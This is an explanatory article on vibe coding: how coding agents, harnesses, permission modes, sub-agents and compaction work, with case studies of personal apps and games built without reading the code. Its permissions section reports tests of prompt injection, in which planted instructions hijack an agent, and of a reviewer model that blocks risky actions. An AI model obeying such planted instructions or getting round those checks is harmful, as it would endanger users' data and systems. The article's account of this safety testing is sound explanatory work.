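# Building software with coding agents without reading the code

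## What does it mean to build software without reading the code?

Vibe coding means building software by telling a language model what to make, trying out the result and asking for changes, without ever reading the code. A language model is a neural network trained on text that writes text or code on request. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, coined the name in February 2025 to describe how he worked on his weekend projects. People who have never programmed can also do it, since they don't need to understand what the model wrote. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler recommends it mainly for disposable programs that will be used only by their maker or by a small group who accept the risks. Such programs are close to what people call personal software, which people make for themselves or a few people close to them.

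### Source code, and why programmers read it

Source code is the text of a program. Programmers write it in a language such as Python, whose rules are strict enough for a computer to carry out the instructions. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives this short example, a function that fetches whatever lies at a web address:

```
def download_url(url):
    return urllib.request.urlopen(url).read()
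```

The first line names the function and its one input, the address. The second opens the address and returns everything there. Someone who tries this on an ordinary web page will get the page and reasonably conclude that the function works.

A programmer who reads the two lines may notice two problems that trying out the program in the normal way would not reveal. The lines set no time limit, so the program can hang if a server never answers. They also accept addresses that point to files on the computer where the program runs. This hardly matters on the maker's own laptop, but on a public website where anyone can type in the address, it could let a stranger read the server's private files.

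This is the reason for code review, in which a programmer, usually not the author, reads new code before it goes into a program that people use. The reviewer normally works from a diff, a list of the lines a change adds or removes. Fowler names correctness, security and maintainability as the weak points of software whose code nobody has looked at, and a reviewer checks for much the same things. A program that is hard to maintain can work today but be so tangled that the next change breaks something. Fowler thinks tangled code makes later changes harder for language models as well as people.

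Programmers also write a test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program behaves as intended. Tests run the code, so they can catch errors without anyone reading it, but only errors that somebody thought to test for. For example, the function above would pass a test that checks whether it returns the right page, even though it exposes private files.

### Language models, coding agents and harnesses

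At bottom a language model continues a text. Given "the cat sat on the", Willison explains, it will almost certainly suggest "mat", and a larger model can continue the opening of a Python function in the same way. OpenAI demonstrated this in July 2021 with a model called Codex, which it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python. On 164 small programming problems the model's first attempt was correct 28.8% of the time, according to Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on the subject. (OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent, and that is what Codex now usually means.)

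A prompt is the request that a user types or speaks. A program is one-shot if it comes from a single prompt. Models read and write in tokens, units of text a few characters long, and companies bill by the token. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds around 500 pages of writing, and some recent models have a window of a million tokens.

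A language model by itself only returns text, so somebody has to copy the code into a file, run it, and tell the model what happened. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results itself until a programming task is done. It does this through a harness, an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Either one may behave quite differently with a newer model, so a result for "Claude Code" is of little use without the model's name and a date.

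### Karpathy's post

Karpathy described vibe coding in a post on X. Michels and colleagues date the post to 2 February 2025 and report about 4.5 million views. Willison (2025) copied the full text to his blog on 6 February, and some later accounts give that date for the post itself.

Karpathy used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant, with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. He dictated most of his requests. Some were trivial, such as halving the blank space around a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. When the editor offered changes, he chose "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs. When he got an error message, he pasted it into the chat without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When a bug remained, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could follow without reading it for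 a while. He thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

Karpathy is an expert programmer who could have read the code but chose not to. A beginner doesn't have that choice, but the name "vibe coding" covers both. Karpathy's post also predates the tools now used for most of this work. Willison points out in *What is agentic engineering?* that Claude Code came out three weeks later. In February 2025 Karpathy was still copying error messages from the program to the model by hand, whereas a coding agent can run the program and read the errors itself. That part of his account is dated, but his description of not reading the code still applies.

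### Where vibe coding stops

Merriam-Webster listed "vibe coding" as a slang and trending term in March 2025, and Collins made it Word of the Year that November. By 19 March 2025, people were already using it for any programming with AI help. Willison (2025) objected to this in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defining vibe coding as "building software with an LLM [large language model] without reviewing the code it writes".

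Under this definition, it doesn't matter who wrote the code. Even if a model wrote every line, Willison calls it software development if a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to someone else how it works. In his own serious work, he won't add code to a project unless he can explain exactly what it does. A user who carefully tests a program for a week without opening a file is still vibe coding. Willison didn't mean the term as an insult. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by then, and he hoped the method would let people without a computer science degree automate the tedious tasks in their lives.

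The broader meaning still prevailed. Willison joked in May 2025 that if any AI help counts, [accepting a single suggested line](#) might too.

Willison (2025) concluded that "there is no clear line". By February 2026, Addy Osmani (2026) was complaining in *Agentic Engineering* that "vibe coding" covered everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow in which people oversee the agents. The disciplined workflow is now called agentic engineering, meaning professional development in which agents write the code and an engineer is responsible for its quality. The boundary between the two has become less firm. By May 2026, Willison had stopped reviewing some of Claude Code's production work, according to Clauday's *Simon Willison Admits Vibe Coding and Agentic Engineering Have Merged*.

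Below, "vibe coding" always has the strict meaning, because research published under that name may well concern code that somebody read with care. Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's boundary, but they note that productivity research has mostly measured programmers who do review the model's code. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, a review of 266 sources. It requires only that a person state the goal mainly in ordinary language and that a model write and revise the code. In a stricter form, the person does little or no line-by-line reading and judges the result by how it behaves. They counted 146 sources as directly about the practice, at any level of review, and only 58 of those were empirical studies or evaluations of tools.

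### The tools, by how much code they show

Michels and colleagues sort the tools into four types, which differ a good deal in how much code they show the user.

Autocompletion shows the user all of the code. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, works inside a programmer's editor and suggests the rest of a line, or the next few lines, as the programmer types. The user has to know where in the code to type, so autocompletion is of little use to someone who can't program.

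Chat-based editors such as Cursor (2023) and Windsurf (2024) still display the code, but the user can describe a change in words and review the proposed edits before applying them. Users can also apply the edits without reading them, as Karpathy did with "Accept All" in an editor of this type.

Browser app builders such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt are for people who don't program. The user describes an app and gets a complete, running version at a web address. The app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. The user can judge the app entirely by clicking around in it.

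Agents such as Claude Code and Codex are harder to classify. They work directly on a project's files and show diffs and command output, so the user may see a lot of code but can ignore it. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) had moved from Cursor to Claude Code by June 2025 and was using it "almost entirely hands-off". He compared himself to an engineering lead with a virtual intern, and leads normally check their interns' work, so he may still have been reading the code. Peter Steinberger described running about a hundred Codex agents on one project without stopping to read what they wrote, the most extreme account that Michels and colleagues found.

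These agents began as tools for the terminal, a window for typed commands that many computer users never open, but some now have desktop apps. OpenAI released a Codex app for the Mac in February 2026, and in July it combined Codex with ordinary chat in the ChatGPT desktop app, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

### The models and their dates

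Most of these tools let the user choose among models from several companies, though Claude Code runs only Anthropic's. Michels and colleagues found that since June 2024, no model had stayed the practical default for longer than about six months. The table lists the main Anthropic and OpenAI releases since Karpathy's post.

Release dates need care because the strongest models don't always reach everyone at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 is not in the table for lack of an exact date, but it was already available when Fable 5.2 came out, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends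 Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) | |
| April–June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (22 May) | |
| July–September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | GPT-5 (7 August) |
| October–December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
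| January–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March) |
| April–June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (June) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) |
| July–September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| October–December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) |

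## How does a coding agent turn a request into a working program?

A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the user's request to the model, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model replies with the next action. This continues until the model replies with a message for the user instead. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, and the user doesn't have to look at any of them.

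### The loop

The harness puts a good deal of other text before the user's request when it sends the request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex sends. It first sends general instructions for the model, a description of each tool, and a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. It then adds any standing instructions the user has saved, the name of the current folder, and finally the request.

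The most important tool is the shell, which runs typed commands and returns their output. Programmers can do nearly all their work this way, so the shell lets the model create files, download software, start a program and read its error messages. Codex also has tools for keeping a plan and searching the web, and users can add others.

To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format that the harness recognizes. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first writes a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes that it has added the diagram. If the user then complains that something is missing, the harness adds the complaint to the conversation and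 the loop starts again.

In outline, the harness does this:

```
conversation = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat:
    reply = ask_model(conversation)
    add reply to conversation

    if reply contains no tool request:
        show reply to user
        stop

    for each tool request in reply:
        if the permission settings or the user allow it:
            result = run(tool request)
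        else:
            result = "not allowed"
        add result to conversation

    if conversation is nearly too long:
        conversation = summarize(conversation)
```

Claude Code uses the same cycle, according to Anthropic. In both harnesses, the model decides when to stop. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works". The basic loop has no independent check that the program does what the user wanted, so when the model reports success, the user has only the model's judgment to go on.

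### What the agent does for the user

A coding agent can write a plan before it writes any code. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads the project and proposes a plan, and it normally can't edit the program until the user approves. This suits people who don't read code, because they can correct a misunderstanding in the plan before it becomes code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a particular action, which suggests that they read the plans.

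Most programs also need dependencies, which are packages of code that other people have published. The agent chooses and installs them with shell commands, though the harness may restrict this. OpenAI explains that Codex has no network access by default, so it normally has to ask before downloading a package. Claude Code's default settings let the agent install packages already listed in the project's files, but block commands that download a script from the internet and immediately run it.

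Once the agent has code it can run, it can deal with errors itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what might follow the prompt "fix the failing tests". The model runs the test suite, reads the errors, and searches for the files responsible. It reads and edits those files, then runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message goes into the conversation and the model tries again.

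Tests are less useful for judging how a program looks. For that, the agent can open the program in a browser with a tool such as Playwright, which lets a script load a page, click on things and take screenshots. The harness passes the screenshots to the model as images. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends giving Claude tools to see, measure or interact with its work, and says that quantitative checks make it easier for Claude to verify its own work. A script can detect that a button does nothing when clicked, but the model has to judge from a screenshot whether a character in a game looks right.

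Screenshots also take up room. When a Claude Code session has too many, the harness stops sending the oldest ones to Claude, and Anthropic warns that Claude can then no longer see them.

### Permissions

An agent that can run any command can also delete the wrong folder or publish a password. Harnesses therefore limit what it may do without asking. Claude Code has several permission modes, Anthropic explains, and the user can switch between them during a session. The main ones are:

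| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project and runs simple file commands freely, but asks before other commands |
| Plan | Explores and proposes a plan, without editing the program |
| Auto | Works without routine prompts, while a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones |
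| Bypass permissions | Runs nearly everything at once, without prompts or safety checks |

Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file write and shell command. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it acknowledged that these requests made it impossible to start a large task and walk away (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions.

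Manual approval offers little protection to someone who can't judge the command on the screen, or even to professionals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who have already approved many prompts.

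Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

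Auto mode also guards against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's nearest equivalent. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

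The second model looks for actions that are destructive or that send data where it shouldn't go, so the user can't learn from its review whether the program is good. Ordinary edits inside the project folder skip this review, so most of the code reaches the user without it.

Codex runs commands in a sandbox that normally confines changes to the project folder. OpenAI explains that in the usual setting, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. The user can answer these requests or leave them to a separate reviewer agent, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

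Mistakes in the project's files are usually easy to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can go back to an earlier state by pressing Esc twice. This doesn't undo changes to an online database or a website that is already public.

### Sub-agents

Everything the agent reads goes into the conversation, and most of it is soon useless. A search through fifty files may turn up one relevant line. OpenAI says a session can become less reliable over time when logs and notes bury the information that matters. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes how the main agent can avoid this by handing part of the job to other agents that work in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so it can read all fifty files and return only a short summary to the main conversation.

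Claude Code has a built-in sub-agent called Explore that can search and read a project but can't change it. Anthropic says the model chooses when to hand work to a sub-agent, using a short description of what each one is for. In June 2026, Codex started sub-agents only when the user asked for them, and by default it allowed at most six agents open at once. Its later Ultra setting lets the model delegate without being asked, according to OpenAI.

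Sub-agents cost more, because each does its own reading and writing. Their edits can also conflict if several work on the same code, so OpenAI suggests using them first for reading jobs such as exploration and testing.

### Compaction

Even with sub-agents, a long job can outgrow the context window. Before that happens, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the full record with a shorter version, and the agent continues from there. A larger window delays compaction but doesn't change how it works.

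Claude Code shortens the conversation by writing a summary, which keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. According to Anthropic, the harness then rereads up to five of the session's most recently changed files. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location and has to open it again to see the contents.

Suppose someone building a household budget program says at the start that refunds should count as negative spending. If compaction drops that detail from the summary, a later change could break the rule, and a user who never opens the code would find out only from a wrong total. The summary can also omit limits on the agent's behavior. Auto mode follows an instruction such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes to the project's shared copy, but the reviewing model reads that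 instruction from the conversation, so compaction can remove it.

Anthropic recommends writing lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a text file in the project folder that Claude Code loads at the start of every session and again after compaction. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a rule in the permission settings.

Codex users once had to type a command to compact a conversation. Codex now does it automatically when the conversation passes a set length. Bolin writes that the result includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the conversation. Because that item is encrypted, the user can't read everything that compaction keeps.

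### The raccoon heist

In August 2026 Willison gave two agents the same prompt and published the results. The idea dated from 2022, when he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to describe a game in which "a team of raccoons go on heists", and used an image generator to make a fake screenshot of it. He attached the description and the screenshot to the new prompt, which he wrote in the notes app on his phone.

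Willison (2026) gives his full prompt in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*. He asked for a 3D game that runs in a browser and works well on a phone. He allowed the agent to use OpenAI's image generator to make textures, the pictures that cover the surfaces of 3D objects. He told it to keep notes, make the game fun, and save its work often so that he could preview it. He also told it to work independently, without asking him further design questions, and left the choice of technology to it.

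Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode made the more successful game. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent worked for 52 minutes. The player is a raccoon in a museum who has to rescue two crewmates. The three then stand on top of one another to get a golden sardine out of its case.

#### What the session cost

Willison has a monthly Codex subscription, so he paid nothing extra. At OpenAI's per-token prices for developers, the session would have cost an estimated $23.28. The model wrote 148,000 tokens. It read 700,700 tokens of new input and 32.5 million tokens of cached input, so about 98% of what it read was cached.

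The total of 32.5 million tokens is larger than any context window because it counts the same text many times. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation on every pass through the loop, with the latest reply and result added at the end.

Some round numbers show how quickly this adds up. Suppose a conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and each pass adds 2,000. The second request is 22,000 tokens long and the hundredth is 218,000. Over those hundred requests the harness sends 11.9 million tokens, of which only 218,000 are new. The remaining 98% are repeats. More generally, if a conversation starts at *s* tokens and grows by *d* tokens per pass, then *n* passes send

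*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of passes, so doubling the length of a session can nearly quadruple the amount of text sent.

Caching keeps this affordable. Before a model can reply, it has to turn the text into an internal working state, which takes a lot of computation. The company running the model saves that state, so if the next request begins with the same text, the model processes only what is new. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* puts the price of cached input at "a fraction of the full input price". Willison's session cost about 70 cents per million tokens, averaged over all its tokens.

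The match has to be exact from the first token onward. If anything near the beginning changes, the model must process everything after it again. Codex therefore adds new information at the end of the conversation where it can, even when a setting has changed. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Users can cause the same problem by switching models during a session, because each model has its own cache.

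#### The eyeballs

In the first version of the game, each raccoon had an eyeball swollen into a giant sphere that floated over its head. The main character's was black with a white pupil and about four times the size of the raccoon's body. Codex had reviewed screenshots while it worked but still missed this obvious fault.

Willison typed, "Why do the raccoons have huge black spheres on them?" Then he typed, "Fix it", and Codex did. He only had to look at the game and describe what was wrong, without finding the line of code that set the size of the eye or even knowing that the sphere was an eye.

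The visual check, the hardest part of the loop to automate, failed here. An oversized eye doesn't stop a program from running or produce an error message, so the model had to recognize it in a picture. The model could evidently correct the fault once somebody pointed it out.

#### The same prompt with Claude Fable 5

Two days earlier, Claude Fable 5 had built its own version in Claude Code. It made a title page first, copied in Three.js, a widely used library for 3D graphics in the browser, and generated the textures. Then it opened the game in a browser and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. The raccoon was invisible in the phone version, and the agent fixed that before continuing.

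The agent's later tests were more elaborate. After adding a guard dog that tracks the player by smell, it wrote a script that moved the raccoon close to the dog, waited a few seconds and recorded whether the dog gave chase. The agent reported that testing also revealed two faults. The game appeared at twice the proper size on real phones, and an invisible layer over the screen shown between levels blocked every tap on the "next night" button, which would have left players stuck after the first level. The agent fixed both without Willison's help.

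It missed some things too. On a computer screen, only the top third of the title picture appears, so the raccoon is missing. One of the metal textures also looked slightly wrong to Willison.

The game itself was the bigger disappointment. The player controls one raccoon, which collects coins and fish in a yard while avoiding guards. Two other raccoons stand by a dumpster and do nothing, although the description specified a team. Willison found the game very easy and rather boring, because a player who has collected everything can only wait for dawn. He called it mediocre as a finished game but very impressive as a starting point from one prompt.

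Fable's tests could check that the dog chased the player and that the buttons worked, but not whether the game was worth playing or resembled a heist. Codex's game matched the idea better but had a fault that anyone would notice within seconds. Each model had only one attempt, and they ran in different harnesses, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

In August Willison still thought that designing a fun game took human skill that neither he nor Claude had. By October 2026 he was somewhat embarrassed to report that telling Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game fun now worked.

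## What have people built for themselves this way?

Most of the programs that people describe building this way are small and serve one person or household. Several replace a commercial app that was shutting down, cost too much or did only part of what its user wanted. Others do something too unusual for any company to sell an app for, such as finding a beeping gadget in a room full of boxes. Some of the builders are professional programmers, and some had never written code. Nearly all the accounts come from the builders themselves, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens.

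### Swim Log and Capture

Tom Scheinfeldt, who works in the digital humanities, asked Claude for a replacement for Commit Swimming, an app he had used for years to log his swims. The app turned workouts typed in ordinary language into data, so typing "8 x 50 freestyle", for example, would add 400 yards to his total. Its developers had begun to phase out the version for individuals in favor of one for team coaches, and Scheinfeldt (2026) writes in *Vibe coding, one year later* that nothing else in the App Store could turn plain text into data this way.

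The result, Swim Log, also tracks gym workouts, plans future ones, estimates calories burned and charts which days he is most likely to swim. In October 2026 he moved the family recipes from his notes app to a second program, Recipe Box. In November he replaced the notes app with his own, Capture. He had tried eight notes apps, and all did either too much or too little. Capture also replaced the paper notebook that held his to-do list, and he can dictate to it through Siri.

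Scheinfeldt had worked on software for other people, and about a year earlier he had used Claude to build AcadiMeet, a scheduling app for academics. This time he set up the folders on his computer, a GitHub repository to store the code online and space on a hosting service. Claude did the rest, and he didn't look at any code. He doesn't give the model version, working time or cost, and he doesn't mention anything breaking.

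He was using the apps when he wrote on 23 November, though Capture was a few weeks old at most. He can see whether a recipe opens or a task appears on the right day. The calorie estimate is harder to judge, because a wrong formula would give an equally believable number.

### A mysterious beep

In the autumn of 2026, something in Simon Willison's box room began to beep, too rarely for him to find it by ear. He had Claude Code build a system to locate it, using two iPads, a phone and two laptops as microphones (Willison, 2026, *Locating the source of a mysterious beep with Claude*). Each device records sound through a web page, and a program on one of the laptops compares the recordings and draws a map.

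He started on his phone by asking Claude Opus 5.5 only for a written description of the problem. While writing it, Claude found *BeepBeep*, a 2007 research paper about measuring the distance between ordinary devices by having them play sounds to each other. Willison then told it to "try and build it". Opus built most of the system, but nobody had run it yet when he moved the work to his laptop. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2, so he used that to run the program, watch what happened and change the code while the devices kept listening.

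The difficulty is that the devices' clocks don't agree, so the program can't simply compare the times at which they heard the beep. After each beep, it therefore has one device play a short chirp, and every device sends in a clip that contains both sounds. The gap between the two sounds in a clip doesn't depend on that device's clock. Let *g* be this gap for a given device, *s* its distance from the device that chirped, *d* its unknown distance from the beep, and *v* the speed of sound. Then for any two devices,

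*d*₁ − *d*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) − *v*(*g*₁ − *g*₂)

The positions of the devices give the distances *s*, so the program can work out how much closer the source of the beep was to one device than to the other. That places the source on a curve on the map, and the curves from several pairs of devices cross near the source. Sound travels about 34 centimeters in a millisecond, so small timing errors matter.

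Willison had hoped that the devices could find their own positions by playing sounds to each other, but this worked badly, so he added a mode in which he dragged their icons to roughly the right places and the program adjusted them. He tested the system by clapping in different parts of the room and checking whether the claps appeared in the right spots on the map.

The program located the beep to within about 40 centimeters, though that figure may be its own estimate of its error, since a similar one appears on its map. Willison dug through the boxes there and found an old carbon monoxide detector that needed new batteries. He doesn't give the time or cost. It is also unknown whether he read the code, though he can explain what some of the files do.

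### The games of October 2026

In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes four browser games that he made within a few weeks without looking at the code, and that he enjoyed playing. He thought of the smallest, Tree Appreciator, on a drive along a tree-lined road. He used one prompt, in which he asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees and told Claude to think hard about making it "both fun and beautiful".

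Willison's *104 posts tagged "vibe-coding"* describes a spot-the-difference puzzle that Claude Opus 5.5 built in three hours and seven minutes in the ordinary Claude phone app. Willison asked for no changes afterwards. Players can turn two nearly identical trees around to look for differences, such as a red mushroom at the foot of only one, and they collect the trees they have finished in a herbarium.

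Willison built Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game, in stages. He first asked for a demonstration of a village seen from above at an angle, in which a wall turns transparent if it would hide a player who has walked into a building. This worked so well that he asked for hills, since the landscape was flat, as well as two basements joined by a tunnel and a mountain with a sleeping troll in a cave. He didn't have to plan any of this at the start, because he could walk around each version and decide what it lacked.

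Battle Drones took much longer. It is a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, in which two armies of drones fight over territory and resources. Willison began it in July by asking Claude Fable 5 for a first design and telling it to ask him questions. In *Battle Drones*, Willison (2026) calls the first version barely a proof of concept. The second had better pictures and a mode in which the computer plays both sides. In October he switched to Opus 5.5 and asked for a massive improvement. This brought new maps and units, but he still got bored quickly.

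For the fourth version, Willison told Opus that the game wasn't fun enough yet. Opus spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the gameplay, and Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the game went from boring to "deeply entertaining" overnight. Later versions added 3D models, random maps and a giant walking robot. One let two people play against each other on nearby phones that exchanged moves as sounds, but the noise gave people headaches, so Willison added online play instead.

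By then Battle Drones had gone through 12 main versions, and coding agents, mostly Claude Code, had saved 321 sets of changes. Willison had reviewed almost none of the code. It is written in TypeScript, a language he has hardly used, and he didn't notice until several versions in that Claude had built the game on Phaser, a library for 2D games.

Fun is a matter of taste, and the main judge here was the person who had asked for the game. Willison also hadn't compared models systematically, though his impression was that GPT-6 Astra was not yet as good as Opus 5.5 at making games fun. But a game that someone makes for his own amusement mostly needs to be fun for him.

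### A fasting timer by someone who can't program

Unlike Willison, Allan Paterson couldn't fix a program by hand. He was a technical manager with 30 years of engineering experience, but he had never written software before 2026. His subscription to an iPhone fasting app had renewed for £68, and he used perhaps a tenth of the app. He wanted a simple timer whose records would go into the spreadsheet of health data he keeps for his cardiologist.

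Paterson (2026) begins *I Built It Instead*, a series of four articles, by explaining why he didn't make an iPhone app. Claude told him that making one requires Apple's Xcode software, which runs only on a Mac, and he doesn't own a Mac. The app would also stop working after seven days without a £79-a-year developer membership. He settled for a web app, a website that sits on the phone's home screen and behaves like an app.

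Paterson spent about an hour in an ordinary Claude chat deciding what the app should do. He decided, for example, that he had to be able to enter the real time the next morning if he forgot to press Stop. Claude turned these decisions into a brief for Claude Code, and he pasted Claude Code's plan back into the chat for a second opinion. He sent the plan back twice before letting Claude Code write any code. The most useful change was to put the app online at the first step instead of the sixth, so he could test every version on his phone.

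Claude Code began building the app at about 15:20 on Friday 18 September. By 21:30 the app was recording fasts and uploading them to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. By then the app had gone through 13 versions and had about 1,800 lines of code, and Claude Code had run around 175 automatic checks. The next day, Paterson added a mood journal in about 75 minutes.

The project took a little over eight hours. He spent a good part of that on tasks he couldn't do by prompting, such as finding out which email address he had used for an old GitHub account and registering the app with Microsoft. For most of the first day, he got screenshots from his phone to his computer by sending them to his wife on WhatsApp. He already paid £18 a month for Claude, so the app cost him nothing extra. He names the harness he used but not the model.

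In one version, a new button didn't appear because the phone had combined the new page with an old copy of the code. In another version, one pop-up canceled the next, so a fast would have vanished without an error message. Claude Code fixed both. It also listed 15 of its own mistakes from the first day, including nearly publishing his brief, which contained his name and a mention of the health spreadsheet.

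One possible error couldn't have shown up until 25 October, five weeks later, when British clocks were due to go back. A fast that night from 8 p.m. to noon would look like 16 hours on the clock but last 17. Claude Code stored the times in a form that avoids the problem and tested a fast across that night. Otherwise, Paterson might have had an unexplained wrong figure in a spreadsheet that his doctor reads.

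Paterson caused another fault himself when he moved his phone's clock forward a day to see whether the mood journal reset at midnight. Later that morning, the app could no longer renew its Microsoft sign-in. It gave no warning, and he discovered the failure only because he went looking. The app now shows a message when this happens, with a button to reconnect.

At the start of October Paterson was still using the timer. It had run perfectly for a few days, and he had just used Claude Code to add a fat-burning marker that he missed from the old app. He doesn't mention reading the code, and he admits that he is running software he doesn't fully understand. He keeps a short list of what the app depends on and what expires, so that he can tell Claude Code where to look if something stops working. He also disagrees that anyone could do the same, since even with his background he found parts of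 it "frazzling".

### Two more builders without programming skills

Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, built a task manager in the spring of 2025, before most people used agents such as Claude Code. He had tried dozens of task tools, and the closest to what he wanted handled today's tasks well but future ones badly. *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (Techdirt, 2025) recounts how he wrote one long paragraph describing his ideal tool and gave the paragraph to two browser app builders, Bolt and Lovable. His requests included a nudge when a task had stayed on the day's list too long and a review every evening.

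Masnick had no coding skills and worked entirely through prompts in plain English. Lovable and another tool each made a first version from the same paragraph, and the versions differed enough to give him a choice. After three days he kept Lovable's. He tried to manage on the free allowance of five prompts a day, and by the third day he was using the program for his own tasks. It is unknown whether he still uses it.

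Edward Farren, who can't code either, took on a much larger project. In 2026 he used ChatGPT to turn a tabletop wargame called *Take That Bridge* into a browser game. He says in *I vibe coded a wargame in 30 minutes* (Farren, 2026) that he supplied the written rules and, when the model struggled with the map, a picture of the map. He had a playable version in less than half an hour, but finishing the game took another 20 to 25 hours, more than 300 prompts and at least 60 numbered builds.

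Farren spent part of that time on design. The first version worked but was bland, so he added mortars, then drones and electronic warfare. Players had been pushing their headquarters forward, but once it controlled the drones, they kept it back and hunted for the enemy's. He learned this only because other people were playing, and he made the game for military education, so it isn't personal software in the narrow sense. He never edited the code himself, but it is unknown whether he read any of it.

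### Household records and small automations

The household app that Grush (2026) describes in *Every household management app I tried came up short* has had more daily use than most. Andrew Grush, a technology journalist, wanted one app for chores, a family calendar and an inventory of household products, but each one he tried lacked something. He first tried to build an Android app with Claude Code. After a lot of work he had a version that more or less ran, but after a few minutes of testing he concluded that finishing it would take far too long.

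He dropped it and asked Claude for a web app, which was much easier. Within about a month it tracked spending, supplies and cleaning, with a separate list of chores for each family member. Keeping several devices in sync was hard, so he first avoided the problem by attaching an old tablet to the fridge with a magnetic case. By August 2026 he had been using the app nearly every day for months and still considered it unfinished. He doesn't make clear whether he read the code.

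Adam Waxman had a PDF from a sleep consultant with rules for a baby's naps, including what to do when a nap fails. In *Software for One* (2026), he reports that he turned it into an app in a week of evenings. He, his wife and their nanny now share a schedule that rearranges itself when a nap runs short.

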